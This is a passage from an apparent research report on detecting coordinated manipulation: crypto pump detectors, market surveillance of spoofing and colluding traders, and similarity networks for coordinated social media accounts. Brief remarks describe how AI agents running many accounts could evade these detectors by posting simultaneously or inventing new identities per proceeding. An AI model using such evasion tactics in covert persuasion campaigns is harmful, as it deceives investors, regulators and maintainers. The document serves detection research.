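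La Morgia and colleagues use "crowd pump" for something different, a rally in which a large crowd buys without effective leadership and often means to hold. Their examples include GameStop and Dogecoin in January 2021. A month after its rally, Dogecoin was still 500 percent above its earlier price. Another case shows why the organisers of ordinary pumps keep the coin secret. A Telegram group with 200,000 members announced that everyone would buy the coin XRP on 1 February 2021. Many people bought days early, and at the scheduled time the group could not push the price higher.

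The system built by Fu and colleagues reconstructs who influenced whom from the order in which channels post. It first gathers messages about the same coin and the same direction of trade into events, starting a new event after a gap of at most three days. Within each event it keeps only the first message from each channel and ranks the channels by time. If channel *r* has rank *l*ᵣ and a later channel *s* has rank *l*ₛ, the strength of the possible link from *r* to *s* is

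*h* = 1 / [*l*ₛ × (*l*ₛ − *l*ᵣ)]

A channel that posts second gets a link of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 from the channel that posted first, while one that posts fifth gets a link of 1/(5 × 4) = 0.05 from the first. The system adjusts these values for the number of other channels that *r* might have influenced. It also measures how often the two channels appear together by dividing the number of events both joined by the number at least one joined. Two channels that shared 6 of 12 events would score 0.5.

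Combining these quantities gives a network of probable influence. A graph neural network then labels each channel as a mastermind or an accomplice. This type of model classifies each point in a network using information about its neighbours. Here it uses the channel's position in the network, how often the price reached the channel's price targets and how far the price rose after its messages. The label therefore doesn't depend only on which channel posted first. In a campaign on the coin SUI, for example, cryptotipstrick followed another channel in one event but was still labelled a mastermind because three others then followed it.

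Fu and colleagues trained the system on messages up to 9 January 2024 and tested it on messages from 5 to 16 February. Masterminds made up about a quarter of the channels in the test. The system reached 80 percent precision and 71 percent recall. A random forest, a simpler method that combines the votes of many decision trees, had the same precision and 67 percent recall, so the neural network added little.

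Fu and colleagues labelled the masterminds by examining the order of messages, the communities of channels and the effect on prices, with no confession or court finding to confirm the labels. The system also uses much of this information as input. They excluded channels with a joking tone or poor grammar, assuming that masterminds are professionals. The scores therefore measure how well the system reproduces their judgement. The results of the system's later deployment are also unclear, because the paper gives both 438 and 290 as the number of masterminds it found over the same eight months.

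Crowd-pumps may not all be manipulation. La Morgia and colleagues describe "signal groups" that sell trading advice in the same format as crowd-pump messages, with a buying range, several target prices and a price at which to cut losses. They treat these as separate from pump groups, although the two sometimes work together. Fu and colleagues identified the most masterminds for bitcoin, whose market is so large that a few Telegram channels are unlikely to move it. Some of the supposed accomplices may have copied a popular tip without being part of a campaign.

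The method depends on the order in which channels promote a coin, so organisers can also defeat it by having the channels post simultaneously. When several channels promoted the coin STORJ at the same time, the system couldn't determine which had influenced the others and found no mastermind. An AI agent that controls ten accounts could easily post from all of them at once, although the timing might itself attract attention.

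### Four ways to detect a pump

An alarm must come quickly to protect anyone from a timed pump. Bolz and colleagues found that after a pump started, prices took an average of 1.49 minutes to peak on the exchange KuCoin and 0.12 minutes (about seven seconds) on Poloniex. The four main types of detector use different inputs, which largely determine how soon they can react.

The oldest type of detector looks for unusual prices and volumes. One published by Kamps and Kleinberg in 2018 compares each hour of trading with the coin's recent history and raises an alarm if both price and volume exceed their thresholds. La Morgia and colleagues rebuilt it and tested it on 317 announced pumps on the exchange Binance. At its strictest setting, it found 79 percent of the pumps, and 52 percent of its alarms were correct. At its most lenient, it found 95 percent, but only 16 percent of its alarms were correct,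 because cryptocurrency prices jump for many other reasons. Because the detector checks hourly data and a pump can start at any point in the hour, the expected delay is 30 minutes, by which time the BVB pump would have been over for more than 25 minutes.

La Morgia and colleagues built a faster detector based on how people buy when they are in a hurry. Careful traders usually set a maximum price, whereas a market order buys immediately at whatever prices sellers are asking. Few traders accept that risk in a thinly traded market, but members of a pump group do because every second of delay costs them money. Binance's public data don't show which kind of order a trader placed, so the researchers treated purchases completed in the same millisecond as one "rush order".

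Their detector divides trading into 25-second intervals. For each interval, it calculates the average and variability of rush orders, trading volume, prices and similar quantities over the previous seven hours. A random forest of 200 trees then uses these figures to classify whether a pump has begun. The two measures of rush orders carried more than a third of the weight, and the three price measures only about a tenth. On the 317 pumps, the detector had 98.2 percent precision and 91.2 percent recall. Five-second intervals made detection faster but reduced recall to 73 percent.

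Those results come from the day of each known pump and the days on either side, so pumps are much more common in the data than in ordinary trading. At 98.2 percent precision, the detector raised about five false alarms in roughly 950 days of trading in individual coins. Binance offered 385 trading pairs in late 2018, and the 317 pumps occurred about once every four days. If every pair produced false alarms at the same rate, monitoring all of them for four days would produce about nine false alarms for each real pump, and precision would drop to around 10 percent. This is a rough estimate, because heavily traded coins may set off fewer alarms and some apparent false alarms may be pumps that nobody recorded.

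A burst of market orders is also a sign that buyers are in a hurry, but not proof that they planned it together. When Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin on 4 February 2021, rush orders surged as they do after a pump announcement, but the buyers were reacting to the tweet and needed no organiser. La Morgia and colleagues found that the pattern differed from a pump's when they used 25-second intervals, so timing helps to distinguish such rallies from pumps. They still proposed retuning the detector to catch these rallies, which would suit an investor who wants to avoid both but not an investigator looking for organisers.

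Announcement classifiers use the organisers' messages and no market data. For *PumpSense* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), annotators reviewed 283,017 messages from 39 pump groups by hand and identified 2,246 announcements. The classifier checks whether a set of 11 consecutive messages includes the start of a pump. Its simpler version converts the messages into a list of words and word pairs, gives more weight to rarer ones, and passes the list to LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained this version on the earliest 60 percent of the data and tested it on the latest 20 percent, which contained 420 announcements. It reached 71 percent precision and 88 percent recall. A larger model, the neural network BGE-M3, reached 89 percent precision and 78 percent recall.

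Much of this success depends on a few stock phrases. "Minutes left" appeared in 41 percent of the groups of messages that contained an announcement and in 2 percent of the others. Moura and colleagues, however, could not distinguish candidate pumps from other discussion by their wording. The two findings are compatible because the messages were meant for different audiences. An organiser has to give members clear instructions, while a promoter trying to attract outsiders has good reason to write like everyone else.

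Mahrous and Di Pietro's system normally checks each message as part of a set of 11, which includes five sent afterward, so it must wait for those five to arrive. They call the detection real-time because LightGBM needs only about nine microseconds for each decision. They also tested versions that use only past messages, but the best result came from one that uses later ones. A useful warning must also name the coin. Matching words against a list of coin abbreviations failed on all 420 announcements, since abbreviations such as FOR and AT are also ordinary words. GPT-4.1 identified the coin correctly 96 percent of the time and took about two seconds. Gemini was correct 95 percent of the time but took 14 seconds, twice as long as the average Poloniex pump takes to peak.

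The remaining approach is to predict which coin a group will pump before the announcement, by looking for the organisers' own purchases. Xu and Livshits trained a model on price movements and other features of coins listed on Cryptopia, and reported an AUC above 0.9. But only 0.3 percent of the cases in their data were pumps, so even a model that ranks coins very well could place many that were not pumped near the top.

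Bolz and colleagues used a simpler calculation on fresher data. For each coin they took measures such as the number of trades, the average order size and the balance between offers to buy and sell, and compared the latest value with the coin's own history:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the latest value, *μ* the historical average and *σ* the standard deviation, which measures how much the value usually varies. If a coin averages 10 trades per interval with a standard deviation of 4, and now has 30, its *z* is 5. The system combines these scores and ranks the coins.

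They tested it on 43 Poloniex pumps, mixing each target with 50 randomly chosen coins. Twenty seconds before the pump, the target was among the top five in 24 cases, or 56 percent, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. One minute before the pump, the figure was only 19 percent, so most of the useful evidence appears in the last minute. Warning about all five coins each time would have flagged 215 coins, only 24 of them correctly, a precision of 11 percent.

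Predicting the target in practice is harder than this test. Because some Poloniex coins had so little trading, the method had to distinguish the target from fewer than 50 other coins, which Bolz and colleagues acknowledge may have improved the result. The exchange MEXC lists 2,738 coins, and many more than 50 would probably remain after filtering for small coins. The test also covered only moments when a pump was about to happen, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm when no pump was coming.

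| Method | Input | Test data | Precision | Recall | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and volume thresholds, strictest setting | Hourly prices and volumes | 317 Binance pumps | 52% | 79% | On average 30 minutes after the start |
| Market orders, 25-second intervals | Individual trades | The same 317 pumps | 98% | 91% | About 25 seconds after the start |
| Market orders, 5-second intervals | Individual trades | The same 317 pumps | 95% | 73% | About 5 seconds after the start |
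| Announcement text, LightGBM | 11 Telegram messages | 420 announcements | 71% | 88% | After five further messages |
| Announcement text, BGE-M3 | 11 Telegram messages | 420 announcements | 89% | 78% | After five further messages |
| Target prediction, top five coins | Trades and open orders | 43 Poloniex pumps | 11% | 56% | 20 seconds before the pump |

Nobody has tested the announcement classifiers and the market detectors on the same data, so the table does not show whether reading messages works better than watching trades. The two methods can complement each other, because an announcement is direct evidence of a plan, even if hardly anyone follows it, and trades show whether people acted.

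### Pumps that never enter the data

Researchers know mainly about pumps announced in groups they could join. La Morgia and colleagues could not monitor groups that communicated in Chinese or Russian, and some administrators deleted their announcements afterwards. Xu and Livshits counted only pumps with a countdown and an announcement, and rechecked any that began at an odd time or had no clear effect on the market. Of the 358 channels on their list, 43 had already disappeared. Mahrous and Di Pietro used only public groups, ten of which produced about 70 percent of the announcements.

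Detectors trained on these data learn to recognise publicly announced, scheduled pumps. Five people who privately agree to buy a coin and praise it for a month would need no countdown and might never cause a sudden burst of orders. The market-order detector's 91 percent recall therefore applies only to announced pumps, and its recall for all pumps could be far lower.

Missing labels can also make precision look worse than it is, because an unrecorded pump counts as a false alarm. When La Morgia and colleagues ran their detector on days outside the original test periods, it flagged 86 events for which they had no announcement. They believe virtually all were pumps by private groups or by groups that had deleted the evidence, since the price movements looked like those of known pumps. That may be right, but the detector selects events for that resemblance, so the resemblance can't confirm that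 they were pumps. Supervised markets offer better evidence, because regulators can find out who placed each order.

The data also go out of date as organisers react to enforcement. The exchange Bittrex hosted 42 of the 54 pumps that La Morgia and colleagues recorded before it warned that it would ban participants, and 48 of the 817 they recorded afterwards. Most of the organisers had moved to other exchanges instead of stopping.

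### Investment chats with invented members

In a pump group, one organiser directs thousands of real people, whereas in some fraudulent investment chats several invented people try to persuade one investor. The US financial markets regulator, the SEC (2025), brought a case of this kind on 22 December against three supposed cryptocurrency trading platforms and four "investment clubs". It alleges that from January 2024 to January 2025 the clubs used social media advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, won their confidence with investment tips and sent them to the platforms, where no trading took place. According to the complaint, investors lost at least $14 million.

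The SEC's investor alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* describes clubs in which a "professor" allegedly commented on the economy and on stocks, while an "assistant" dealt with the members. Members allegedly praised the tips and posted screenshots of supposedly successful trades. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that, according to the complaint, fictitious members had shared manipulated screenshots. An investor who saw these posts would have taken them for other customers' experiences. Because each character had a different role, a search for accounts with matching messages might have found nothing. Such a search could also miss the AI that posed as a fellow listener in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment.

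The clubs said that AI had generated their tips, and some of their advertisements used deepfake videos of financial professionals. AI agents could pose as club members cheaply, but neither the SEC's announcement nor its alert says that any did.

A similar case ended on 16 June 2026, when a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against four entities and two individuals over the alleged fake trading platform NanoBit. The SEC had alleged that participants posed as finance professionals in WhatsApp groups to build investors' trust. The defendants did not defend the case, so no trial tested the evidence. Both cases concern the direct theft of deposits rather than pump-and-dumps. The US indictment described in Investment Executive's *Fake advisory firms in 'ramp-and-dump' scam* is a closer match. It alleges that at least two sham advisory firms used social media and WhatsApp chats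 to persuade people to buy Nasdaq-listed shares of foreign companies.

Pump detectors would have been little help to the investors in the December case. No real trading took place, so there were no orders or prices to analyse, and the conversations were in WhatsApp groups that outside researchers were unlikely to be monitoring.

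## How market surveillance works and what carries over to persuasion

Unlike researchers studying cryptocurrency pumps, regulators of supervised stock markets have a settled procedure for tracing a suspicious pattern to a named person.

Suppose a trader wants to sell a block of shares for more than anyone is bidding. He places the sell order through one broker. He then places several large buy orders through a second broker on another exchange, intending to cancel them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. He sells his shares and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing, or layering when the false orders are placed at several prices. Neither broker has much reason to suspect it, because the first sees only a sale and the second sees only cancelled orders.

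### From an order to a referral

Surveillance starts with a record of what happened. In the United States this is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which follows orders in listed shares and options from entry to execution or cancellation. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), regulators used to pull data from several incomplete systems and could not practically follow an order once brokers had routed it, split it or combined it with others. FINRA, the self-regulatory body that supervises US brokers, processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. That is more than twice the 2020 figure.

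The record must also connect the sale with the cancelled buy orders. Each broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a coded value and sends it to a separate part of the system, which converts it again into a customer ID that the broker never sees. The original number never enters the audit trail. Because both brokers start from the same tax number, the two sets of orders carry the same ID, and an analyst can see that one customer was selling on one exchange while placing and cancelling buy orders on another.

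The ID does not reveal who the customer is. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individuals with US tax numbers, because it judged that the risk of a data breach outweighed the benefit. On 13 January 2026 it approved an amendment that drops these details for all customers, including companies and foreigners, and removes those already stored. A regulator who wants a name now has to ask the broker. In the spoofing case this mainly causes a delay. Two cousins who trade together are harder to find, because their separate tax numbers give them separate IDs and the audit trail no longer shows that they share an address.

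There were proposals to abolish the ID, and some industry commenters questioned whether the customer database was still needed. A group of exchanges replied that they could not supervise trading effectively without the ID. A package of cost cuts in March 2026 kept the ID, according to the law firm Katten. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that the package also shortened the history available to investigators.

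In a larger change, the SEC proposed on 20 November to rescind Rule 613, which created the audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC (2026) had noted in April that the system's running costs had grown well beyond its 2016 estimate. Under the proposal, the SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and Congress would pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would continue to report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

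Surveillance programs search the record for known kinds of abuse. Besides spoofing and layering, FINRA looks for wash sales, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity, and for marking the close, in which someone trades just before the market shuts to move the closing price. FINRA used to define these patterns with written rules, which triggered an alert whenever trading met a list of conditions. In FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), a podcast transcript, two staff members describe replacing most of the rules for manipulation with neural networks that learn from examples. For some kinds of manipulation they had too few examples and had to find or construct more. They also found it harder to show that the new system worked, because a neural network has no written rules to check it against.

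Searching across markets matters because offenders seldom use only one exchange or broker. About 90 percent of FINRA's cross-market share-trading alerts involved more than one exchange, and about 70 percent involved more than one broker, according to an undated Behavox interview, *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*. In 2025 FINRA's cross-market surveillance covered all trading in US-listed shares and options, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

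People then review what the programs flag. At FINRA, analysts discuss the results with data scientists, who add or remove training examples and retrain the models. FINRA refers some cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

In the European Union, banks, brokers and trading venues must run their own surveillance, so they are the first to review trading. A broker with a "reasonable suspicion" that an order or trade could be insider dealing or manipulation must notify the national authority without delay. The duty covers attempts and cancelled orders as well as completed trades. The broker doesn't have to prove anything, so a report only starts an inquiry.

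### How many reports lead to action

Official figures do not show how often suspicion turns out to be justified. FINRA made 1,369 market abuse referrals in 2024, down from 1,935 the year before. Its published statistics leave out how many alerts its analysts reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of those alerts.

The same gap exists in Europe. National authorities received 5,981 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2024, according to the *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The total was 6,763 including notifications that did not meet the legal definition, and 57 percent of that total alleged insider trading and 41 percent manipulation. ESMA breaks the figures down by country, sender, type of asset and alleged offence, but not by outcome.

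The United Kingdom comes closest to publishing the whole sequence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 3,806 reports in 2025. Of these, 679 concerned manipulation, and nearly all the rest concerned insider dealing. The FCA assesses every report, then closes it or opens a preliminary review to gather more information, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). Reports it closed in 2024 had taken 80 days on average. It had 71 preliminary reviews open on 30 September 2025.

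Few of these reports become formal investigations. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the FCA opened three enforcement operations in its markets category, which covers market abuse. That is one for about every 1,270 reports received in 2025, although the two periods differ by three months. This ratio does not measure the reports' precision, because one operation can draw on many reports and cover several people, the FCA may pass a report to a foreign regulator, and a report too weak to investigate alone may still be correct. A formal investigation does not prove a report correct either. The FCA closed 36 operations of all kinds that year, 16 of them without further action.

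### Finding traders who act together

A shared customer ID shows that several accounts belong to one person, but detecting a plan shared by several people requires comparing their behaviour. Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, developed such a comparison using the register of Finnish shareholdings. They examined the 11,385 investors who traded Nokia shares on at least 20 days between October 1998 and December 2003. These investors accounted for 99.83 percent of the volume traded.

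For each investor and day, they recorded whether the investor mainly bought, mainly sold, or did both in almost equal amounts. These categories ignore trade size, so a household can be compared with a bank. They then counted the days on which two investors did the same thing and calculated how likely that much overlap would be by chance.

Suppose both investors were active in the market over *T* days. One bought on *a* of them, the other on *b*, and they bought on the same day *n* times. If each had spread their purchases at random, the probability of at least *n* shared days would be

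*p* = Σ C(*a*, *x*) × C(*T* − *a*, *b* − *x*) / C(*T*, *b*), summed over *x* = *n*, *n* + 1, and so on

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of *m*. This is the same calculation as for drawing *b* balls from an urn of *T* balls, *a* of them red, and getting at least *n* red ones. It allows for how often each person trades, so two very active investors need far more shared days than two occasional ones before the overlap becomes surprising.

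If two investors each bought on 20 days out of 1,000, they would share 0.4 buying days on average by chance. The probability of sharing three or more is about 0.6 percent, which is significant at the common 1 percent level. But 11,385 investors form almost 65 million pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of buying, selling and doing both. With 583 million tests, a 1 percent threshold could produce up to 5.8 million links by chance alone.

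Tumminello and colleagues therefore used two stricter thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1 percent by the number of tests, so a link counts only if the probability of it arising by chance is below about 1.7 in 100 billion. The two investors in the example would then need nine shared days instead of three. The false discovery rate correction is looser because it limits the expected share of chance links among those accepted, while Bonferroni limits the risk of accepting even one.

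| | Bonferroni correction | False discovery rate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Investors linked to at least one other | 3,118 (27%) | 10,435 (92%) |
| Links | 36,664 | 330,404 |
| Clusters | 356 | 390 |
| Largest cluster | 527 investors | 3,000 investors |

Many of the clusters were closely synchronised. In 55 percent of the Bonferroni links, the two investors matched both when they bought and when they sold. Only 12 links joined investors who regularly did the opposite of each other.

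The method works best where people act often. *Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015) later applied it to several shares and found far more linked investors for Nokia, the most popular share, than for any other. Nokia's network had 576 investors under the Bonferroni correction and 1,518 under the looser one. The next largest network, for the paper company Stora Enso, had 67.

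The test needs a small change to detect insider rings, which are groups that trade on the same confidential information. Investigators therefore focus more on the days before takeover announcements and profit warnings than on ordinary trading days. They can count how many of these announcements two people both traded ahead of and calculate the chance of that overlap in the same way.

Some colluding traders trade with one another, which leaves more direct evidence. A collusion set is a group whose members trade among themselves far more than with outsiders. Suppose five accounts each make 1 percent of the trades in a share. If the exchange matched traders in proportion to their activity, each account would trade with the other four in about 4 percent of its trades. If the real figure is 60 percent, and the accounts' holdings hardly change from week to week, they may be passing the same shares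 in a circle to make the market look busy. The same comparison picked out the simulated campaign agents that mostly reposted one another. The comparison is less reliable for a rarely traded share, because the same few people will trade with each other repeatedly even if they aren't colluding.

### Why trading alike does not prove a plan

The looser correction linked 92 percent of active Nokia investors to at least one other investor. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them were colluding, and Tumminello and colleagues don't claim that they were. They deliberately did not examine why the groups traded as they did, but suggest that the investors may have used very similar strategies.

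The makeup of the clusters supports ordinary explanations for the similar trading. Households were over-represented in the largest cluster, while government bodies and non-profit institutions were over-represented in several smaller ones. Six of the 30 largest clusters consisted mainly of investors who bought and sold about equal amounts on the same day, probably market makers and day traders. People with similar jobs, advisers or rules about when to sell can trade alike for years without meeting.

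The null model also ignores news, because it accounts for how often each investor trades but assumes a trade is equally likely on any day. Tumminello and colleagues considered this acceptable because the number of investors buying or selling varied less than tenfold between days. But if Nokia announced bad results and 500 people sold the next morning, the calculation would count this as weak evidence of a link between every pair of them. If this happened every quarter, investors who follow company results may become linked. The test would be right that their trades are not independent, but the cause would be public information.

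Coordinated trades can be lawful even when one person controls them all. A fund manager who runs 40 funds may buy the same stock for all of them within an hour. The orders follow a single plan, but the manager has deceived nobody.

Investigators therefore need other evidence. They ask the broker who owns the accounts and who gives the instructions, and look for family ties, shared employers or money moving between the suspects. Messages can show an agreement directly, and some conduct, such as repeatedly selling at a loss to the same buyer, is hard to explain without one. Informants also help. The FCA reports that more than 40 percent of whistleblowers' disclosures over 12 months led to direct action, though those disclosures cover every kind of financial misconduct. Gathering all this evidence takes time, and 15 of the 36 operations that the FCA closed in 2025/26 had lasted more than five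 years.

### What a regulator's inbox or a code project lacks

A regulator reading public comments, or a maintainer reading endorsements of a code change, also has to judge whether they are independent, but with much less evidence.

| | Supervised market | Regulator's inbox or code project | What follows for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Every order across all exchanges, including cancelled ones | Only messages that reached this inbox or page | A campaign aimed at several bodies looks small to each, so pooling records helps |
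| Verified identity | One ID per taxpayer, and a broker who knows the name | Often just a name and an email address, or a free account | The number of names is not the number of people |
| Measurable outcome | Prices and volumes, recorded almost continuously | A ruling months later with many causes, or an accepted code change | The effect rarely confirms that a campaign took place |
| Visible profit | Gains that investigators can trace to accounts | A benefit that may go to someone who never wrote, or to many honest people | Who benefits suggests where to look, but does not identify the organiser |
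| Deadline | Seconds or minutes in a pump | A fixed closing date for comments, and usually none for code | Honest comments also bunch before a closing date, while a maintainer can usually wait |
| Proof of agreement | Authorities can demand records and question suspects | A maintainer has no such powers, and an agency may have none over commenters | The evidence may justify discounting messages without justifying an accusation |

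The lack of history is the most serious statistical problem. The Nokia investors had each traded on at least 20 days, whereas most people who write to a regulator about a rule write only once. Suppose 200 people each send one letter during a 60-day comment period, and every day is equally likely. About 330 of the 19,900 possible pairs will share a day by chance. Each pair has a 1 in 60 chance of doing so, and with only one letter per person, no pair can show a less likely match. The test used on the investors therefore cannot detect synchronised letter-writers in these data, however well organised they are.

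The method can work if authorities pool their records. If two commenters have each taken part in 20 out of 1,000 proceedings, the calculation is the same as for the two investors, with proceedings in place of trading days. With as many participants as in the Nokia study, nine shared proceedings would pass the Bonferroni threshold. Trade associations and campaign groups would also pass it, since they regularly respond to the same proposals. The SEC's plan for the audit trail is likely to produce an example. Many of the exchanges and brokers it affects will probably file comments shortly before 25 January, some with arguments supplied by the same association, as they are entitled to do.

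Pooling also depends on lasting identities. A trader who opens a second account keeps the same tax number, but an organiser with AI agents can invent new names for each proceeding, and those names have no history to compare. Verified identities would therefore help detect coordinated persuasion. Even an anonymous ID like the one in the audit trail would limit how many separate commenters one person could pose as. However, requiring an ID would deter some honest commenters, and it would not stop an organiser from recruiting real people to submit letters written by an agent.

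Coordinated influence is in some ways easier to check for in a code project than in an inbox. The public discussion is complete and dated, and the maintainer can examine the proposed change without trusting anyone who vouches for it. In the myNetwork incident, the student found the malware by examining the change. The endorsements mattered only because the maintainer might have relied on them instead of inspecting the code. When 200 residents write to the regulator about headaches near a factory, the regulator can't set the letters aside in the same way, because they are much of the evidence.

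Profit is a less useful clue outside a market. If a proposed safety rule fails, the opponents who gain may include the manufacturer that organised a letter campaign, competitors who had no part in it, and customers who sincerely wanted a cheaper product. A spoofer's gain, in contrast, appears in a particular account minutes after the false orders that produced it.

Some campaigns target decisions that do have a market price. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) combines Reddit discussion with market data in a daily risk score for each stock. The volume of discussion makes up 25 percent of the score, sentiment 15 percent, and signs of automated accounts, similar wording and unusual trading 20 percent each. To measure similar wording, the system takes up to 200 posts and calculates the percentage of pairs that are nearly identical. Small campaigns barely raise this percentage. If 20 of the 200 posts were copies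 of one another, they would form only 190 of 19,900 pairs, or about 1 percent.

There is little evidence that this combination works. Neela had only three cases labelled as manipulation, with 30 normal days for comparison, and used synthetic social media data because the original Reddit posts were unavailable. The system flagged GameStop 22 days before its peak in January 2021. But much of the GameStop buying was openly organised, so this does not show that the system can recognise a covert campaign.

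### A decision leaves no collapse behind

The table understates one difference, which could undermine the whole comparison. In a pump, the price rises and then falls back. The fall is strong evidence that the rise had no lasting basis, and it shows when the deception worked and how much it cost. A decision swayed by persuasion has no comparable reversal. If a regulator delays a product after receiving 200 hostile letters, the product stays off the market. It may have been dangerous, even if one competitor wrote every letter. The regulator may also have intended to delay it anyway. Without a second, identical regulator who received no letters, nobody can measure what the campaign changed. On this view, researchers have borrowed a detection method from a field where later events expose the fraud, and persuasion never provides that evidence.

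Market surveillance depends less on a price collapse than this suggests. Insider trading accounted for more than half of the notifications in the EU in 2024, and it normally causes no collapse, because the price stays at its new level after the confidential news comes out. The duty to report also covers attempted manipulation, which may not move the price. Analysts can recognise a wash sale because the buyer and the seller are the same person, whatever happens to the price afterwards. The Nokia study compared only who bought and sold on which days, without using prices.

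These methods examine the inputs to a market, and a decision has inputs too. If two supposedly unrelated engineers endorse a code change and one controller runs both accounts, their independence is false even if the maintainer rejects the change or the change is harmless. The maintainer can, at least in principle, establish this without working out what he would have decided otherwise, and he needs to know it to weigh the endorsements.

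The reply is more convincing for detection than for testing. Researchers could score the pump detectors because they had announcements and prices to compare with each alarm. An alarm about a regulator's inbox can't be scored unless someone investigates it, so researchers have to test their detectors on exposed campaigns or ones they stage themselves.

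## Network signals: which accounts act on the same things

A network detector compares accounts by the things they act on, such as the links they share or the posts they repost. This resembles the comparison of Nokia investors, with links or posts in place of trading days. Two accounts can be similar even if they have never followed or replied to each other, which matters because members of a covert campaign usually pretend to be strangers. Researchers can test these detectors on posts that Twitter (now X) published from thousands of accounts it had removed for taking part in information operations.

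### Building a similarity network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) describes a general form of the method that many later detectors follow. An investigator starts with a guess about how the campaign behaves. If she suspects that it promotes a particular website, she counts how often each account shared each link. She could also count reposts, hashtags or images. She leaves out accounts with very little activity, because one or two links are not enough to compare.

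She then gives rare items more weight. Thousands of unconnected people may share a newspaper's front page, whereas two accounts that share the same obscure blog post have something more unusual in common. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF). Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, define it for item *j* as

idf(*j*) = ln(1 + *N* / *n*(*j*))

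where *N* is the number of accounts and *n*(*j*) the number that used the item. If account *a* used the item *c*(*a*, *j*) times, its weighted count is

*x*(*a*, *j*) = *c*(*a*, *j*) × idf(*j*)

The similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weighted counts:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *x*(*a*, *j*) *x*(*b*, *j*) / [√Σ *x*(*a*, *j*)² × √Σ *x*(*b*, *j*)²]

Each sum runs over all items. The result is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

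Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 accounts shared a newspaper story and 10 shared a blog post. The story has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, and the blog post a weight of ln 101, or about 4.6. Two accounts each shared two links, one as popular as the story and one as rare as the blog post. Their similarity is 0.95 if they have only the rare link in common and 0.05 if they have only the popular link in common. Without the weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

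The investigator now links each pair of accounts whose similarity is above zero, removes the weak links and looks for groups among the accounts that are still linked. The simplest groups are connected components, sets of accounts linked to one another directly or through other accounts. Many studies instead use the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more internal links than a random arrangement would produce. It can split a large component into several groups.

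In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues examined 11,669 Twitter accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in the Syrian civil war. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten reposts, linked the rest by how similar their reposts were, and kept the strongest 0.5 percent of the links. Two prominent groups emerged, one reposting messages supporting the White Helmets and the other messages opposing them.

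A group found this way need not be deceptive. Pacheco and colleagues also linked accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on 22 October contained 404 accounts that posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president after deaths from gun violence. The app produced the posts, so the accounts were not independent, but their owners may simply have signed up to protest.

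Removing weak links is the least satisfactory step. A rule that keeps the strongest 0.5 percent of links will do so even if the data contain no campaign. Fixed similarity thresholds have a different problem, which is that typical similarities vary with the platform and the kind of item. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually choose these thresholds arbitrarily and cannot safely reuse them on other data.

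### Why raw overlap misleads

Whether an overlap is suspicious depends on how many items are in circulation. Suppose two accounts each shared 20 of 1,000 equally popular links. If they chose independently, they would have 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 links in common on average. If only 100 links were circulating, the average would be 20 × 20 / 100 = 4.

Suppose the two accounts have five links in common. The formula from the Nokia study puts the probability of an overlap at least this large at about 1 in 40,000 when 1,000 links circulate and 36 percent when only 100 do. A rule that flags every pair with five shared links would therefore treat both cases the same, even though chance alone would often produce such an overlap when only 100 links circulate.

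Even very unlikely coincidences occur by chance among millions of pairs of accounts, so a detector that tests every pair needs a correction for multiple tests, like the one in the study of investors.

Some items are more popular than others. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2011), in *Statistically Validated Networks in Bipartite Complex Systems*, accounted for this by sorting items into classes of equal popularity and testing each class separately. In one example, where the right answer was known independently, they compared 66 organisms by the protein families in their genomes. Every pair shared at least one family, so raw overlap linked all 2,145 pairs. After the test and a Bonferroni correction, 216 links remained among 58 organisms, in seven groups that made sense as evolutionary lineages.

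Sorting items into classes becomes impractical when popularity varies as widely as it does on social media. Rarity weighting solves only part of the problem, because it adjusts for how popular an item is but not for how active the accounts are. Using hashtags from a Cuban information operation, Silva and colleagues simulated pairs of equally active accounts that chose hashtags at random, in proportion to each hashtag's popularity. The median similarity was about 0.2 when each account used hashtags ten times and above 0.9 when each used them 500 times.

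Two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 percent of the time for the more active pair. A threshold on similarity alone can't separate the two pairs.

### A null model for several kinds of item

Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the data to calculate what chance would produce, but left this for future work. Silva and colleagues, who include two members of the earlier team, published such a method in October 2026.

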